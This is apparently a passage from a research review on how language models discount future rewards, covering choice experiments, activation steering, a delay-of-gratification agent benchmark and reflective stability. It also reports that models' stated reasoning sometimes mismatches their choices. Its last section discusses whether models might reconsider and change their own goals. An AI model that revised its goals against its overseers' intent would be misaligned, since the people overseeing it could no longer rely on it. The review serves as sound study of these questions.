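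The written reasoning did not always match the choice. In one case the 4B model's reasoning favored taking $14 today, but it chose $280 in 19 days. In another it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but switched when the later sum rose to $925, though its reasoning was almost the same both times. A model's explanation of its choice is therefore weak evidence of what produced the choice.

### When longer waits need smaller rewards

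A discounter of any kind should want a larger premium for a longer wait. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested this on models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families with choices such as $11 today or $25 in seven days. For each model they fitted the probability of choosing the later sum as

P = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂p),

where d is the number of days between the two payments, p is the premium as a proportion of the sooner sum, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model is indifferent where P is one half, which means that the premium it needs is −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂.

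For most of the models, the fitted choices showed no orderly trade-off between delay and premium. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters required a smaller premium for a longer wait, even when it reasoned first. The clearest exception was the Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, whose required premium rose with the delay, although the size of the increase depended on whether it reasoned first. The tests covered only these three families of openly available models, so the failures may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

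The indifference formula describes a straight line. If b₀ is zero and the sooner payment is today, it is exactly the hyperbolic discounter's rule, a premium of kd, whereas an exponential discounter's required premium would curve upwards. So a good fit would not be independent evidence of hyperbolic discounting either.

The design included the most important comparison for time consistency. Some questions offered a payment today or one in 14 days, and others offered a payment in 14 days or one in 28. An exponential discounter wants the same percentage premium for waiting in both cases, while a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 wants 140 percent in the first and 58 percent in the second. But the formula uses only the gap between the payments, which is 14 days in both cases, so it averages the two kinds of question.

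In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling a model to be patient changes its patience. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model for the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. They used that number to calculate a discount factor, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95.

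Telling a model to be future-oriented or present-oriented could therefore move its discount factor by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that limit. GPT-4o discounted more when told to think of the future. Some models, including Grok-3, gave the same answer in every trial, while a small Llama model's answers were scattered. A fixed answer might reflect a firm preference or, just as easily, a habit of returning a particular number. Following an instruction to be patient shows that a model understands the instruction, which is different from having a time preference of its own.

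### Choosing under a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran a larger test on 30 models. Each of the 960 questions offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Most of the questions also stated a date by which the result would be judged. When that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time, so taking it was the correct answer however patient the model was. These questions test whether a model takes account of a deadline, and give little evidence of how it discounts.

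The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time. Most openly available models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer scored below 50 percent. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model the researchers studied in most detail, scored 50 percent because it nearly always chose whichever option came first in the question.

The researchers argue that the Claude models succeed by following a crude rule of taking the early payment whenever the deadline is less than ten years away. The evidence is mixed. The larger sum arrives at ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly would also switch there. The better evidence is that the choices of two smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, began to depend on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away, though those of Claude Opus 4.7 did not.

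Questions without a deadline come closer to measuring time preference. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year payment every time when that option came second in the question and 23 percent of the time when it came first, so its overall rate of 62 percent is not good evidence of a moderate preference for waiting. Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94 percent of the time, and order had little effect.

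GPT-5.4 took the ten-year payment 62.5 percent of the time when it was $100,000 and always when it was $300,000 or more. Waiting nine and a half more years for the $100,000, which is five times the earlier payment, amounts to a return of about 18 percent a year, compared with 33 percent for the $300,000. A model could reasonably accept a 33 percent return and hesitate over 18 percent because of what the money could earn elsewhere. As with people, choices between sums of money don't isolate pure time preference.

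### Changing the preference from outside

Researchers can also alter a model's patience directly, using a technique called activation steering. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers record these while the model reads short-term answers and again while it reads long-term ones, then subtract the short-term average from the long-term average. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model runs can push its choices towards the long term, and subtracting it can push them towards the short term.

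Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised the odds that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 would give a long-term answer rather than a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. The effect was strongest in layers 19 to 22, and stronger interventions made the model's writing worse. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, got larger effects in a 32B model. Shenk worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent. Mráz and Shenk built the steering direction from questions about plans and priorities, then tested it on choices between a sum of money now and a larger sum after a delay of an hour to ten years. On average, the unaltered model needed the later sum to be 2.67 times the immediate one to choose it. Steering the model towards the short term raised this to 8.34, and steering it towards the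 long term lowered it to 1.12. Most of the change came at long delays. A random direction of the same size had smaller effects, and their sign did not consistently match the sign of the steering.

These numbers come from the strongest push, which was very large compared with the model's normal activations. Mráz and Shenk also warn that the direction may capture more than time, because long-term answers tend to be more abstract and more concerned with prevention. Pushing the model along it might make its choices more patient partly by making its reasoning more abstract.

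Retraining is another way to install a preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) trained an openly available model to match chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices then followed those targets closely. They did not try this with time preference. In all of these studies, the researchers decided what to change, and none of the models chose a new time preference for itself.

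### Whether stated choices guide longer tasks

Someone who relies on a model to run a project needs to know how it will behave over weeks, and its answers to questions about money may have little to do with that. The most direct evidence so far on how models' answers relate to their behavior concerns preferences other than time preferences. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 standard tests of how much they care about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three multi-round games in which these aims conflict, such as one about sharing a common resource.

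Preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict the models' behaviour in the games. But preferences estimated from one game helped predict behaviour in the others, which suggests that the models had some stable tendencies that the tests missed. The same could be true of time preference, though Abels and colleagues did not test for it.

They did allow for discounting, by fitting a constant discount factor to each player's choices and a separate probability that the player looks only one step ahead. They treat both as part of how a player makes decisions, not what it values. The distinction matters because an AI model that ignores distant rewards due to poor planning would plan further ahead if it became more capable, while one that cares less about those rewards might not.

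Mráz and Shenk offer limited evidence connecting stated choices with planning. They applied the same direction to a benchmark in which the model plans a multi-day trip within a budget and other constraints. A moderate push towards the long term raised the share of common-sense checks the plans passed, while a very strong push towards the long term or a push towards the short term lowered it. The model writes the whole itinerary at once, so this doesn't show how it would behave if it carried out the plan day by day.

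### Waiting minute by minute

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapts the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one treat immediately or wait for two. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had to decide each simulated minute whether to eat or wait, and was told how many minutes had passed. Eating earned 1 point, and waiting about 20 minutes earned 2.

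Over 19,200 runs, 12.5 percent of agents ate at the first opportunity and 75.9 percent waited to the end. Many agents had personas that gave them an age or a craving for sweets, and these had large effects. The odds of eating in any minute were 66 times higher for an agent playing a child than for one playing an adult. Nearly all agents without personas waited. Requiring an agent to question itself before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42 percent, though the researchers had expected it to help agents wait.

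The remaining 12 percent or so waited at first and ate later. Discounting doesn't explain this apparent preference reversal. An agent that waits with n minutes to go prefers 2 points in n minutes to 1 point now, so 2D(n) is greater than 1. A minute later, D(n − 1) is at least as large as D(n), so the agent should still wait. This holds for exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic agents. Reversals of the kind Strotz described need the smaller reward to start in the future and then come near, but here it was available from the start.

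Some agents may have given in because they saw others eat, since agents that could see their peers ate more often. Randomness could also explain many of the failures. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and an average chance of eating of less than 1 percent per minute would produce about as many late failures as were observed. These small chances add up over a long task, so an agent could fail to keep a long plan even if its preferences never changed.

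### Testing for reversals and self-binding

Testing whether people reverse their preferences requires questioning them on two dates. For a language model that answers each question in a new conversation, one date would be enough. Its parameters don't change from day to day, so if the question doesn't mention the date, it will choose between 16 now and 30 tomorrow the same way on Monday and Tuesday, apart from random variation. This makes it time-invariant in Halevy's sense, so its answers from a single day would show whether it reverses its preferences. A first step would be to analyse Tak and colleagues' two kinds of 14-day question separately.

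Buchanan and Foster found that changing an option's place in the list, or adding a third option that was clearly worse, changed how strongly models preferred one investment to another. Which investment they preferred mostly stayed the same, except where a model was close to indifferent. Tests for preference reversals depend on those close cases, so researchers should vary the order and wording of the options before attributing a switch to time.

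An agent that keeps notes during a long task is harder to test. On Tuesday it might read that it planned on Monday to wait for the later reward of 30, and wait for that reason. It would then behave like a resolute agent or one with a fixed-origin discount function, although without the notes it might have taken the earlier reward of 16. An experiment could offer agents the same two dated rewards early in a task and again when the first was due, and compare agents that keep their notes with agents that lose them. None of the studies in this section did this.

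None of these studies let a model bind its later choices or rewrite its own discounting. The closest, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), examines whether language models would keep their goals if they reconsidered them. It calls a property of an AI system reflectively stable if the system would preserve it when given the choice to modify itself. By this definition, a sliding hyperbolic discount function is unstable, for the reasons Miller and Yampolskiy gave, while a fixed-origin one is stable.

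Lucassen and colleagues looked for two warning signs in OpenAI's models of the time, without letting the models modify themselves. The first was a tendency to reconsider a strategy whenever doing so would change what the model does next. To measure this, they started GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a method that could not solve a given equation and recorded when the models switched to another. The second was unstable preferences, which they tested with an experiment on circular preferences. Both signs increased with scale and capability. The researchers were concerned that a model that often reconsiders its plans might eventually reconsider its goals as well.

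Two years later, the evidence on cycles looks more reassuring. Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models on choices between investments and found almost no cycles. Tak and colleagues found that models that reason before answering follow the axioms of rational choice more closely than models that don't. These studies used different questions from those of Lucassen and colleagues, so they don't show that the earlier result was wrong. An agent can also avoid cycles every day and still reverse its preferences from one day to the next.
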